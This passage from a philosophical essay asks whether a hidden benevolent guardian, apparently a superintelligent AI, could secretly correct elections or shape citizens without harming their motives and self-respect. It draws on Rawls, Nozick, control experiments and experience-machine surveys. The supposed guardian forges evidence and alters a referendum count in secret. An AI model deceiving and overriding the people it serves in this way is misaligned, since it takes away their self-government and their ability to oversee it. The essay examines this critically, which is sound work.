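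Other evidence points the other way. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) studied the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had included parents in the working group that planned the fine, and it justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The amount rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. Because the town introduced these measures together, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to consultation and how much to tougher penalties.

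Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, gave online participants a written version of the day-care situation. In their initial results, fines reduced the lateness participants anticipated, and there was no sign of the shift in moral concerns that the first study had proposed. People may, however, act differently in a real day-care center than they expect to in an imaginary one.

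### What control did to generosity

In a laboratory experiment, Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, looked more directly at how people respond to distrust. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) describe the design in *Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, has 120 units of money and can give any amount to another player, the principal, who receives double that amount. An agent who gives 30 units keeps 90, and the principal gets 60. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the choice free or openly impose a minimum.

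The minimum that a principal could impose was 5, 10 or 20 units, with 140, 144 and 134 participants respectively. When it was 5 or 10, most agents gave less if the principal imposed it than if they were left free, and principals who imposed it earned less on average. When it was 20, the gains from forcing selfish agents to give more roughly canceled the losses from discouraging generous ones. Most agents who gave less when controlled told Kosfeld and Falk that they took control as a sign of distrust. The effect disappeared when the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum.

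Ploner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 364 students in Jena, Germany, and Trento, Italy. Control still discouraged some agents, but the loss rarely outweighed the gain. In a further test, 228 people received a flat fee, so nobody's decisions affected anyone's earnings. The harm from control then outweighed the benefit, which suggests that people resent control more when their resentment doesn't reduce their earnings. The published study, *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012), covers four repetitions with 476 participants. It largely confirms that hidden costs exist but finds that they are usually too small to weaken economic incentives much.

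These experiments give step 3 only modest support. They measure behavior, and a guardian powerful enough to catch every offender could make people behave well whatever happened to their motives. They also involve small sums and brief relationships, whereas citizens might live under a guardian all their lives. But they suggest that people's reactions to control depend on where it comes from. The French parents helped plan their fine, and the agents did not resent a minimum that expressed nobody's distrust. A guardian whose powers citizens had debated and approved might therefore harm their motives less than one that simply announced itself. The Israeli results also give some support to secrecy, because if the habit of relying on one's conscience is hard to recover, a guardian that revealed itself by mistake could not repair the damage by withdrawing.

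### How much secrecy the argument supports

A guardian could conceal itself by staying silent or by deceiving people. If a parliamentary inquiry asked whether an unknown agent had interfered in elections, the guardian could offer no evidence and let the inquiry continue, or it could forge records to prove that nobody had interfered. The argument from motives supports silence at most, because citizens can keep their moral motives as long as they don't know for certain that the guardian exists, even if they suspect it does.

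Kant and Hick both leave open whether God exists. Kant thinks moral people have good reason to believe in God, as long as their belief is faith and not knowledge. A guardian on this model would be more like Tegmark's protector, whose existence many people doubt, than one that nobody has imagined. But people who are unsure whether a guardian exists might still fear it. A man who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a guardian punishes tax evasion with life imprisonment may pay his taxes out of caution. Concealment therefore protects citizens' motives only if they have little reason to suspect that the penalties are severe.

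A known guardian could also try to protect citizens' motives by promising never to reward or punish anyone. Citizens could not enforce the promise, but they might come to trust it if the guardian kept it for decades. But if the guardian still stopped every fraud before it succeeded, officials would gain nothing by cheating, so honest ones would give up nothing by refusing. Citizens might also stop watching the ballot boxes.

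A narrower promise would avoid most of these problems. The guardian could announce that it would prevent engineered plagues and similar catastrophes but leave elections, courts and taxes entirely to citizens. Officials could then get away with taking bribes, and elections could go badly wrong if nobody watched them, so citizens who knew about their protector would still have every occasion to act from justice. The conclusion that only a hidden guardian leaves room for acting from justice is therefore false for societies that need protection only from outside dangers.

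Citizens might also respond to a known guardian with trust and goodwill, not only with fear, hope or dependence. According to Rawls's psychological laws, people tend to respond this way when they see that someone means them well. Citizens might therefore become more just by living with a guardian that openly treated them justly. But they might also become more attached to the guardian than to one another, which would strengthen their sense of justice less.

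The defender can reply that some societies would fail if the hidden guardian promised to stay out of their politics. But in those societies the guardian has to be a correcting or forming one, and both kinds interfere with the motives that secrecy is supposed to protect.

### Guardians that change the motives they are meant to spare

Hick writes in *The Problem of Evil* that a person must be free to act wrongly as well as rightly. A correcting guardian leaves citizens free to choose wrongly but may undo the results. Suppose a clerk refuses to falsify election returns and loses a promotion for it. The guardian would have restored the true count anyway, but she didn't know that. Kant would surely give her full credit. He describes an honest man who refuses to join in slandering an innocent person, although his friends abandon him and a prince threatens his life.

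Her colleague would have exposed the fraud if he had seen evidence of it, but the guardian removed the evidence before he came to work. If Paytas and Timmermann are right that people discover their moral freedom through conflict, the guardian has taken away one of his chances to do so. Even though nobody would fear it, a hidden guardian that did this often would have the same effect as a known guardian that deterred every fraud.

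A correcting guardian may also use false evidence to get citizens to act, as it did in society A. The taxpayers did not resume paying out of fear, but the guardian chose the false figure because it knew how fair-minded people would respond.

A forming guardian goes further, since it chooses citizens' motives. If it gave children honest teachers and difficult choices, and let them make up their own minds, they would have much the same chance to develop a sense of justice as children anywhere. If it instead raised them so that injustice never tempted them, they would have nothing to overcome. They would be closer to Kant's puppets than people who obey out of fear, who at least know why they obey.

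### Motives and beliefs compared

People can act from good motives on false beliefs. A woman who donates to a fake famine charity, for example, acts generously even though she has been deceived. True beliefs don't guarantee good motives either, since a man who knows his charity is real may donate only to reduce his taxes. The table compares different forms of guardianship by the purity of citizens' motives and the truth of their beliefs.

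| Situation | Citizens' motives | The beliefs on which they act |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | A mixture of conscience, habit and fear of ordinary penalties | Sometimes false, but open to correction |
| Known guardian that stops or punishes every wrong | Fear, hope or dependence may crowd out justice | True about who holds power |
| Known guardian that prevents only outside catastrophes | Much as with no guardian, if citizens trust its promise | True about who holds power and what it will do |
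| Hidden idle or shielding guardian | As with no guardian | True about one another, but incomplete about their situation |
| Hidden correcting guardian | Free of fear of the guardian, but with fewer occasions to resist temptation | Often false about officials and fellow citizens |
| Hidden forming guardian | Perhaps sincere, but chosen by the guardian | Possibly true about institutions, but mistaken about where their convictions came from |

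Having no guardian compares well on both motives and beliefs, but it doesn't help a society that would collapse without one. If a society is threatened only from outside, a known guardian with limited powers does as well as a hidden one on motives and better on beliefs. Secrecy has an advantage only if the society needs political correction and its citizens would react to a known guardian with fear or dependence.

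How much this advantage is worth depends on what kind of moral motive we care about. Kant's dutiful person keeps a promise whether or not other people keep theirs, so false beliefs about her neighbors don't change her main reason for acting. Rawls's citizens are willing to do their part when others do theirs, so they cooperate partly because of what they believe about others. In society B, where half the population would never willingly pay the tax, a fair-minded taxpayer thinks she is sharing a burden with her fellow citizens. Her motive is as good as it seems to her, but many of the people she means to be fair to are taking advantage of her, and the guardian keeps her from finding out.

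## Which social bases of self-respect survive concealment

The fair-minded taxpayer in society B doesn't know that many of her fellow citizens are taking advantage of her, so she has no reason to feel slighted. She thinks she belongs to a nation of equals who each carry a share of the burden, and this belief helps her respect herself. Rawls wanted a just society to give its citizens this kind of support, and he thought it might be the most important of the primary goods. These are things citizens need whatever their aims, such as rights, opportunities and income.

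### Where self-respect comes from

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls divides self-respect into two parts. The first is a person's sense of her own value, including a secure conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out. Without it, she sees little point in her projects. The second is confidence in her ability to carry out her plan, so far as that is within her power, and she gives up on her projects if she lacks it. Rawls thinks the parties in the original position would therefore give up almost anything to avoid social conditions that undermine self-respect.

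Rawls names two everyday sources of a person's sense of her own value. One is activity that calls on her abilities, since people enjoy using skills they have developed, and enjoy it more as the skills become more complex. The other is appreciation from people she esteems in turn. Rawls measures complexity against each person's own abilities, so people don't have to be gifted to benefit. A mediocre choir can give its members what they need if the singing stretches them and they value one another's efforts. Rawls thinks everyone needs at least one group like this.

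A hidden guardian need not disturb a choir's singing or its audience's pleasure. Under an idle, shielding or correcting guardian, the singing is the choir's own and the audience's pleasure is real. A forming guardian may have given the singers and audience their taste for choral music, but they still enjoy the concert.

Rawls adds that such groups are usually enough only where citizens also respect one another in public life. People want status, and if a society attaches it to income, one person can rise only as another falls. A society that attaches status to the basic liberties can give everyone the same secure position, because those liberties can be equal. A cleaner and a banker, for example, have different incomes, but their votes count equally. Rawls concludes that self-esteem in a just society rests on the publicly affirmed distribution of rights and liberties. A guardian that interferes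 in politics also interferes with this source of self-esteem.

### A fact and its recognition

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls admits that his earlier book did not clearly separate self-respect from the conditions that support it. The primary good is the social bases of self-respect, not the attitude itself. A society gives this good to a woman when it secures all her rights, even if she despises herself because of an illness or a cruel childhood, and denies it to a man by enslaving him, even if his sense of his own worth is unshakable.

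Rawls's two main examples of these social bases are "the institutional fact that citizens have equal basic rights" and "the public recognition of that fact", to which he adds public recognition that everyone endorses the difference principle. The taxpayer in society B may be wrong about what everyone endorses even if she is right about her legal rights.

A guardian can affect the fact and its recognition separately, which gives four possible situations.

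| | Citizens publicly affirm that they have equal rights | Citizens do not affirm this |
|---|---|---|
| They have equal rights | Idle and shielding guardians, unless their power counts as part of the constitution; a forming guardian, though it has arranged the affirmation | A republic whose elections are now honest, but whose citizens have discovered an old falsification and no longer trust any count |
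| They do not have equal rights | A correcting guardian that overrides their votes | Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator, if everybody knows that votes decide nothing |

The correcting guardian's place in the table depends on what recognition means. If recognition is a kind of knowledge, citizens whose votes don't count have lost both social bases, because nobody can recognize a fact that doesn't exist. But to recognize can also mean to grant a status, as when one government recognizes another. Citizens under a correcting guardian may still do this for one another. They listen to their opponents, accept defeat politely and would be ashamed to jump the queue at the polling station. Their respect is sincere, even though they are wrong about the powers they think they share.

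People's self-respect may depend mostly on this sincere respect. Rawls thinks unequal liberty destroys self-esteem because people with less of it feel their lower rank when they try to take part in public life. Nobody feels this under a hidden guardian. But Rawls limits how a society may support self-respect. He considers a caste system in which few people feel envy or humiliation because everyone believes that nature or providence assigned them their station. He rejects this arrangement because a well-ordered society may not spread false or unfounded beliefs to keep envy in check.

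Rawls's argument against utilitarianism applies the same restriction. People asked to accept worse prospects for the sake of a larger total may lose some self-esteem. A utilitarian might hope to avoid this by encouraging citizens to believe in some other principle. Rawls replies that the utilitarian must defend the principle as one that everybody knows society follows, and must count any loss of self-esteem that this knowledge causes. A society with a correcting guardian in effect follows the rule that a vote stands unless the guardian objects. If citizens would feel diminished on learning of this rule, that counts against it by Rawls's reasoning, even if they never learn of it.

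### One referendum in fifty

The damage to equal political liberty is easier to judge in an example. Imagine a republic where everyone believes that every vote counts equally. It has held fifty referendums, and in forty-nine the government published the true result. In the other, 54 percent voted to close a religious minority's places of worship, and a correcting guardian altered the count to show 54 percent against.

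In one sense, the citizens' belief that their votes counted equally is true even of the altered referendum, since no one's vote affected the result. Stark (2012), in *Rawlsian Self-Respect*, explains that Rawls considers two ways of restricting liberty. A society can give some people less than others, or it can give everyone the same smaller amount. Among themselves, the republic's citizens suffered only the second kind. If the guardian counts as a member of their society, they also suffered the first, because they had less liberty than the guardian did.

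Although forty-nine of the fifty results stood, citizens may have kept less than 98 percent of their power to decide, because the guardian did not choose at random which result to change. Suppose that forty of the referendums were on matters such as whether to build a bridge, and that the guardian would have accepted either answer. The other ten put somebody's basic rights to a vote, and it would have accepted only one answer to each. The voters gave that answer nine times and the opposite answer once. The guardian therefore interfered in only one referendum, but the voters had the power to decide only forty. In the other ten, including the nine where the guardian did not interfere, the official result would have been the same however they had voted.

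This doesn't yet show that anything is wrong. A bill of rights enforced by a court could remove the same ten questions from the vote, and few people would say that it humiliates voters. But citizens would then know which questions they may decide, so the right they publicly recognize would be the one they have. Under the guardian, they recognize a right to decide all fifty questions, but their actual right is smaller.

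An idle guardian makes no false announcements, so citizens at least know how their neighbors voted. If it would never overturn a result, citizens decide all fifty questions themselves, and the minority in the example loses its places of worship. If it would overturn an unjust result but none ever occurs, citizens decide only forty, though no one could tell this from the republic's history. Whether this unused power lowers their standing is a question about domination, meaning subjection to another's uncontrolled power to interfere.

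The altered referendum also separates having a liberty from having it recognized. Citizens recognize an equal political liberty that they did not fully have, while members of the religious minority still have a legal right to worship that most of their compatriots voted to take away.

A woman on her way to prayers the next morning therefore thinks that most of her neighbors stood up for her. If a court had saved the building, she would have known that they hadn't. Since Rawls thinks self-respect normally depends on the respect of others, the guardian can say that it spared her a real injury. But it also prevented her from answering her neighbors, who never have to explain themselves to her because she sees no need to argue with them.

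The majority also has a complaint. Rawls thinks the parties would accept a duty of mutual respect, which includes a willingness to explain one's actions, especially when overruling someone's claims. The voters who wanted to close the buildings were wrong, but as citizens they were still owed an explanation, and the guardian told them only that they had lost.

### Success when failure is impossible

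The second part of self-respect, confidence in one's abilities, raises a different problem. In *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) considers how a much more intelligent agent might spoil people's lives by helping them. Its help might be so strong that what happens to them no longer depends on their choices. Or they might believe its help is so reliable that they stop making an effort, like some children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund.

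Secrecy could solve the second problem, since people can't lean on help that they don't expect. Yudkowsky considers this and remarks that pretending there would be no rescue didn't work very well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the American central bank. He grants that a superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but objects that people can want things to be true of the world as well as of their own minds. A person may want to really steer her own life, and a convincing impression of doing so won't satisfy that want. In another essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that people are happier when they steer their own lives. This is a weaker objection to a hidden guardian, because the happiness might depend only on the impression.

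Yudkowsky shows how help can weaken the link between choice and outcome by imagining an AI whose goal is for someone to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250. On one view, she made 99.975 percent of the money. On another, she made no difference to the total, because if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted this and given her the whole million. On this second view, an AI that gave her $1,000,000 regardless of what she was going to earn would help her far more, yet interfere less with her control over her life.

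The table extends his example to other levels of earnings.

| What she earns herself | Her total if the AI tops her up to $1,000,000 | Her total if the AI gives her $1,000,000 outright |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

With the outright gift, every dollar she earns adds a dollar to her total. With the top-up, her work doesn't affect her total until she earns more than a million, after which the total depends entirely on her work. Readers who replied to the essay proposed a similar test, asking what would have happened if she had worked more or less hard, and whether the result would have changed in proportion to her effort.

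A guardian that only prevents a republic's collapse resembles the top-up. It guarantees a minimum level of justice, whatever citizens do. But if they build better schools than the guardian would have required, the schools are their own achievement. The higher the guardian sets the minimum, the less is left for citizens to achieve themselves.

A success can also belong to the person who earned it even if she could not have failed. Suppose an election board faces five attempts at fraud. A competent board, which catches 90 percent of attempts, has about a 59 percent chance of catching all five, while a careless board, which catches half, has about a 3 percent chance. Without a guardian, a perfect record is about nineteen times as likely from a competent board as from a careless one, so the members of a board with that record have good reason to be confident.

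Now suppose that whenever the board misses a fraud, a correcting guardian slips the evidence onto an auditor's desk. A competent board and a careless one will both have perfect records, so the record is no evidence of competence. A competent board that caught all five frauds without help earned its successes, but its members cannot know this from their record. The members of a careless board that missed three take credit for work they did not do and never learn which of their methods failed.

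Help does not in itself undermine self-respect. Rawls thinks belonging to a group supports people's confidence partly because it makes failure less likely and comforts them when things go wrong. But unlike a hidden guardian, a colleague who catches an auditor's mistake usually tells her about it, and she can later do the same for him.

The other guardians do less harm here. Under an idle guardian, citizens' failures are real, so their successes are good evidence of what they can do. A shielding guardian may leave them overconfident about foreign dangers, but their record in running their own institutions is accurate. A forming guardian can give people abilities they would otherwise have lacked. If it taught a woman to reason well by choosing her teachers, she really does reason well and is mistaken only about who deserves the credit.

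Yudkowsky proposes improving the rules of the world and otherwise leaving people alone. He observes that people will pray to anything that resembles a god, but nobody prays to gravity to spare an airplane. Gravity doesn't adjust itself to individuals, so people learn how it works and use it. They could do the same with the improved rules if those were stable and simple enough to understand. They can't do this with a correcting guardian, because it adjusts each result separately. A citizen who tries to learn how elections work from her country's history is unknowingly studying the guardian's decisions.

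### Pride in a shared achievement

Citizens can be proud of what they do together as well as of their individual successes. Besides the orchestra, Rawls mentions both teams in a well-played game, which is a useful comparison for politics because politics usually has losers. In *A Theory of Justice*, he explains that each player wants to win, but all of them also want a good play of the game. They get this only if they keep to the rules, the sides are fairly matched and everyone feels that they are playing well. The losers can share in this achievement, and a party that has lost a clean election can likewise be proud of having taken part.

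Rawls allows that a game may serve social purposes that none of its players know about. So a guardian might have plans for a republic that its citizens don't share, without spoiling what they achieve. But if somebody secretly moves the ball whenever the wrong side is about to score, the players have not had the good game they all wanted. In the altered referendum, the side that had really lost celebrated a victory, while the real winners gracefully conceded.

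The pride the citizens deserve for the fifty referendums does not depend on how many they had the power to decide. In nine, they voted to protect someone's rights. They had no control over the official result, because the guardian would have protected those rights anyway, but they have every reason to be proud of how they voted. In the altered referendum, they may be proud of a tolerance that most of them rejected. They had complete control over the forty ordinary questions but perhaps less to be proud of, since voting for something like a bridge takes no great virtue.

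Rawls thinks citizens can value having maintained reasonably just institutions over a long time and gradually reformed them, despite some lapses. He also notes that democratic peoples want to distance themselves from past periods of injustice. The republic's citizens cannot distance themselves from their worst vote, because the guardian has removed it from their history. If the true count had stood, a later generation might have reopened the places of worship and been rightly proud of it. The minority would have suffered in the meantime, which is a strong reason for the guardian to act, though not for it to act in secret.

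### What Rawls meant by self-respect

How badly a guardian damages self-respect also depends on which attitude the social bases are supposed to support. Many critics think Rawls confused two attitudes. He defines self-respect as confidence in one's plans and abilities, but much of his argument concerns citizens' sense that they are one another's equals. A person can have either without the other. For example, a novelist with full political rights may think her work is worthless, while one who is denied the vote may be confident in hers.

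In *Perhaps the most important primary good*, Eyal (2005) agrees that Rawls confused self-respect with confidence in one's particular plans and capacities. He argues that correcting the confusion would force Rawls to accept illiberal policies. According to Stark, Eyal thinks that most of *A Theory of Justice* relies instead on a person's confidence that she has the dignity of persons, an idea that comes from Kant.

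If self-respect is confidence in one's plans, it can easily survive a hidden guardian, which could even increase that confidence by arranging undeserved praise for people's work. If self-respect is confidence in one's equal dignity, and its social basis is equal citizenship, a correcting guardian undermines that basis by taking away part of citizens' equal citizenship. An idle or shielding guardian may leave it intact.

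*Three kinds of self-respect in Rawls* offers a way to keep both ideas. It starts from Stephen Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which we owe to anyone as a person, and appraisal respect, which we give people for their merits. It then adds "value-confidence", or confidence in the value of one's chosen way of life. On this view, a correcting guardian could leave a novelist's value-confidence intact and still undermine the basis of her self-respect as a citizen.

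Eyal also finds an unstated principle in Rawls, which requires a society first to make each social basis of self-respect equal and then to make it as great as possible. He argues that for Rawls this principle ranks above even equal liberty. The guardian could use it to defend altering the referendum. All citizens lost the same power to decide, so they remained equal in that respect, whereas closing the minority's places of worship would have publicly marked some citizens as inferior. This defense is serious but incomplete, because the social bases include public recognition, and the false count did not make the majority recognize anyone as an equal.

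Stark rejects the charge of confusion. She points out that people value their own ends almost by definition, so it would be odd for a theory of justice to worry about whether they do. She proposes that self-respect is the belief that one's contribution to social cooperation matters. Her example is Marty, who works as a cook but cares most about coaching soccer. To respect himself in this sense, Marty need only think that cooking is worth doing and that society has a place for it. He needn't think that it ranks above selling real estate, or even that it suits him especially well. Stark acknowledges that this departs from what Rawls literally wrote, but argues that it fits all his arguments about self-respect.

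On Stark's reading, most people's self-respect is safe under any guardian because their contributions are real, as Marty's is when customers eat his meals. The people at risk are those who contribute by keeping institutions just, such as auditors, judges and voters. Stark takes Rawls to hold that institutions wrong citizens by encouraging them to believe that their contributions don't matter, whatever effect the belief has on their lives. A hidden guardian doesn't encourage anyone to believe this, though it might give many people reason to believe it if they found out about the guardian.

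Whether they would be right depends on how much the guardian does. A competent election board's work matters even if a guardian would have caught its mistakes, just as a goalkeeper's save matters even if a defender stood on the line behind him. A careless board is in a worse position, because the guardian produced most of what looks like the board's success. Stark notes that in rare cases an adult may have almost nothing to offer, and that encouraging self-respect in such a person would mean encouraging a false belief. Rawls avoids this problem by assuming that all citizens can cooperate fully. The problem would return if a guardian took over more and more of a republic's political work, because citizens who once had plenty to offer would have little left to contribute.

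## Whether self-respect can be harmed if nobody finds out

Citizens who have little left to contribute, and who never learn this, will probably go on respecting themselves. Someone who thinks the guardian has harmed them all the same could mean any of four things:

- they feel worse about themselves;
- their lives go worse for them, whatever they feel;
- they lack something that justice entitles them to;
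- the guardian wrongs them.

A guardian can make people feel worse even if nobody discovers it. Villafranca, the engineer in Asimov's story, suffered from his disgrace without ever learning that the Machines had probably caused it. But the citizens discussed here, by hypothesis, neither learn about the guardian nor suffer from anything it does, so it doesn't make them feel worse.

The other three claims might still be true, and one can be true without another. A burglar who searches an empty house, takes nothing and leaves no trace wrongs the owner without making her life worse. If lightning burns a pensioner's check, he lacks money he is entitled to, though nobody has wronged him.

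### Whether a life can go worse unnoticed

The argument that secrecy prevents harm has two premises. The first is that self-respect is an attitude, which the guardian leaves unchanged. The second is the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can make a person's life worse unless it affects her experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers who accept this requirement hold that winning a Nobel Prize improves a life only through its effects on experience, such as pleasure. In *Activity, Consciousness, Well-Being*, Theunissen explains that Richard Kraut goes so far as to deny that the quality of a woman's life depends on whether her friends really care for her, or whether anyone reads the work to which she gave her best years. Presumably, on his view, it wouldn't depend on whether anyone counted her vote either.

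An example from Derek Parfit makes the requirement attractive. A traveler meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and she hopes he will recover. He does, but she never hears of it. It would be odd to say that her life has gone better as a result. But that may be because the recovery is a fact about him. If her own marriage were a sham, that would be a fact about her life, even if she never found out.

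In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. If only experience mattered, none of this would be a misfortune for him unless he suffered from it. Nagel thinks the natural explanation is that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, so its badness can't consist in that unhappiness.

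This explanation also applies to citizens who would be distressed to learn about a guardian, since they would presumably be responding to something objectionable. But people can be distressed by a wrong that has not harmed them. Nagel's argument shows that there was something to object to before the discovery, but a further argument is needed to show that it made anyone's life worse.

Nagel's case also differs from the guardian's because a benevolent guardian doesn't despise anyone. The closest match is the woman whose neighbors voted to close her place of worship. The guardian altered the count, so she thinks they stood up for her. Her neighbors betrayed her, and the guardian is only hiding it.

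Fischer (2009) argues in *Our Stories* that Nagel's man would be badly off even if he could not have found out about the deception. In his variation on Frankfurt's story about Black and Jones, the false friends arrange for someone named White to make sure that the man never learns the truth, but White never has to do anything. Everything that happens to the man is the same as before, so it is hard to see how White's presence could keep the deception from being a misfortune. If undiscovered deception makes citizens' lives worse, a guardian therefore can't remove the harm by becoming better at hiding.

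Robert Nozick's experience machine separates experience from reality more completely. It can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or bringing about world peace. Once inside, they don't remember choosing it, so they enjoy their pleasures without knowing they are artificial. Nozick expected most people to refuse to spend their lives in it. He thought they want to do certain things as well as experience doing them, and to be a certain kind of person.

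Citizens of a hidden guardian's republic really argue, vote and pay taxes among real people, so they are not in an experience machine. But Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn someone into whatever kind of person she wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce any result in the world that she would have produced herself. A forming guardian resembles the transformation machine, except that it acts without being asked. A correcting guardian that restores an honest vote count resembles the result machine, since it gives voters the outcome they would have produced without the fraud. If it reverses an honest vote, it denies them the outcome they produced. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live people's lives for them.

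The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained how an event can harm someone who never hears of it. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he describes harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things she has a stake in. If someone spreads a lie about her among people whose good opinion she values, her interest in her reputation suffers at once. Feinberg also distinguished the fulfillment of a want, which occurs when the wanted thing comes about, from the satisfaction a person feels when she believes it has. *The Elements of Well-Being* makes the similar point that people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about almost everything except whether they feel satisfied.

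On Feinberg's account, a correcting guardian can set back a citizen's interest in governing herself together with her equals, but some citizens have a larger stake in this than others. The guardian can therefore take the same political power from two people and harm one much more than the other. A man who votes out of habit and cares most about his garden loses very little, while a woman who has campaigned for honest elections for thirty years loses much of what she was working for if her victories were really the guardian's.

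Someone might still deny that the campaigner herself is worse off. Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Most people think his life is worse than the life of a man who has the same experiences but isn't deceived. But Kagan suggested that a person's well-being might depend only on the condition of his mind and body. If so, the businessman's life could go worse without his being worse off. Even then, the campaigner would have reason to object, because she wanted her life to contain real achievements, not just to be well off herself.

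Whether someone has been harmed also depends on what their life is compared with. If the republic would have collapsed without its guardian, the campaigner may be far better off with the guardian than without it. She has lost something only compared with a life in which she succeeded by her own efforts, or one in which the guardian told her the truth in time for her to do something else.

### Surveys about experience machines

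Nozick's argument relies on most people refusing the machine because they value reality. Since 2010, several philosophers have tested this. Felipe De Brigard reversed the story, asking American undergraduates to imagine learning that someone had connected them to a machine by mistake and that their lives so far had been a simulation. They could stay and forget the conversation, or return to their real lives, which he described differently to different groups.

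In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students either Nozick's story or one of several alternatives. In one alternative, a stranger named Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. Students had to decide which life would be best for Boris from then on, ignoring the effects on anyone else. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave people online a revised version in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

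Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared a machine with a pill in 2018. In a later online survey, described in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers offered Americans a machine that would simulate improved versions of the people they loved. He told one group that their family and friends had already entered their own machines.

| Survey | Alternatives | Chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
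| De Brigard, prison version | Stay in the machine, or return to a maximum-security prison | 87% of 24 |
| De Brigard, Monaco version | Stay in the machine, or return to life as a multimillionaire artist | 50% of 24 |
| Weijers, Nozick's story | Enter the machine, or remain in reality | 16% of 79 |
| Weijers, Boris's story | A more enjoyable machine life for Boris, or a real life | 55% of 77 |
| Hindriks and Douven, machine | Enter the machine, or remain in reality | 29% |
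| Hindriks and Douven, pill | Take a pill that gives pleasure, or refuse it | 53% |
| Rowland | A machine life for Boris, or an equally happy real life | 10% of 81 |
| Weijers, later survey | Enter the machine, or remain with family and friends | 42% of 140 |
| Weijers, later survey, family gone | Enter the machine, or remain without family and friends | 68% of 101 |

De Brigard attributed his results largely to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. People who think they live in reality want to stay there, and people who imagine living in a machine are much more willing to stay in it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) also mentions risk aversion. But his original groups were small, and he didn't test Nozick's own story on them. The 87 percent figure comes from people whose alternative was prison. Rowland points out that the gap between the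 prison and Monaco versions fits the view that people value both pleasure and reality and weigh one against the other.

Weijers changed Nozick's story into Boris's in stages. Reducing distractions raised the share who chose the experience machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, and saying that the stranger had already lived partly in the machine and partly in reality added another 12. Only the last change was meant to neutralize the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken the bias. Status quo bias therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of people's resistance to the machine.

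According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill tests something different because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. It gives people pleasure that may not fit their circumstances but doesn't change their beliefs about those circumstances. Citizens under a correcting guardian have the opposite problem, because their feelings fit their beliefs but some of those beliefs are false.

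Rowland's result may be weaker evidence that reality matters than it looks, because of what Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the freebie problem. Nobody can be certain that only experience matters, so if people give up nothing by choosing reality, it makes sense to choose it just in case. People who choose it for this reason may not be willing to give up much for it. Rowland also didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, but this is a less serious difficulty, since only one of the 73 people who chose reality explained that it made no difference.

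The same reasoning applies to disclosure. If a guardian could tell citizens the truth without endangering them or their institutions, even a small chance that the truth matters would be a reason to tell them. But if disclosure would destroy the republic, this reasoning doesn't settle whether the guardian should tell them.

Surveys about a deceived man come closer to the guardian's case, because he has real relationships but a mistaken view of them. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, describes experiments in which Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron asked people to rate a cheerful man's life before and after revealing that his family and friends despised him. His feelings dominated the ratings, whether participants were judging if he was happy, doing well or living a good life. But the deception mattered more to whether he was doing well than to whether he was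 happy. Kneer and Haybron's *Happiness and well-being* (2024) found all the terms they tested far more sensitive to psychological than to external conditions. The Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) discusses an earlier study by Haybron in which people called a deluded man happy but denied that he had well-being.

Bronsteen and colleagues also asked 1,253 people to rate how well life had gone for an imaginary painter, investor or soccer player, on a scale from 1 to 7. Changing his happiness from low to high raised the average rating from 3.86 to 6.68. Changing his achievements from low to high raised it from 5.42 to 6.71, although the stories described him as equally happy. He wasn't deceived, so the study doesn't directly test hidden guardianship. But the results suggest that ordinary people don't think experience is all that matters, even if they think it matters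 most.

These answers are only indirect evidence about well-being. If most people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation may be that reality is good for them, but status quo bias could also explain their answers. Weijers also observes that people confidently say whether an event they never experience can affect their lives, then often say the opposite when asked about an insult behind their backs. The surveys make it reasonable to think that undiscovered deception makes a life somewhat worse, but hard to claim that it ruins one.

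De Brigard's experiment also shows how a guardian might misread its citizens. Suppose the guardian ran a political version of it, secretly telling a few citizens the truth, asking whether it should carry on, and then erasing their memories. If most said yes, they might simply be reluctant to change the only society they had known.

### Entitlements and wrongs

Someone can lack what she is entitled to without knowing it. Suppose a hospital owes a nurse $3,000 a month but pays her $2,900 and falsifies her pay slips. She may be content, but the hospital still owes her the other $100. The primary good that Rawls calls the social bases of self-respect doesn't depend on feelings either. If a guardian can discard a woman's vote whenever it disapproves, she lacks part of this good, however confident she feels.

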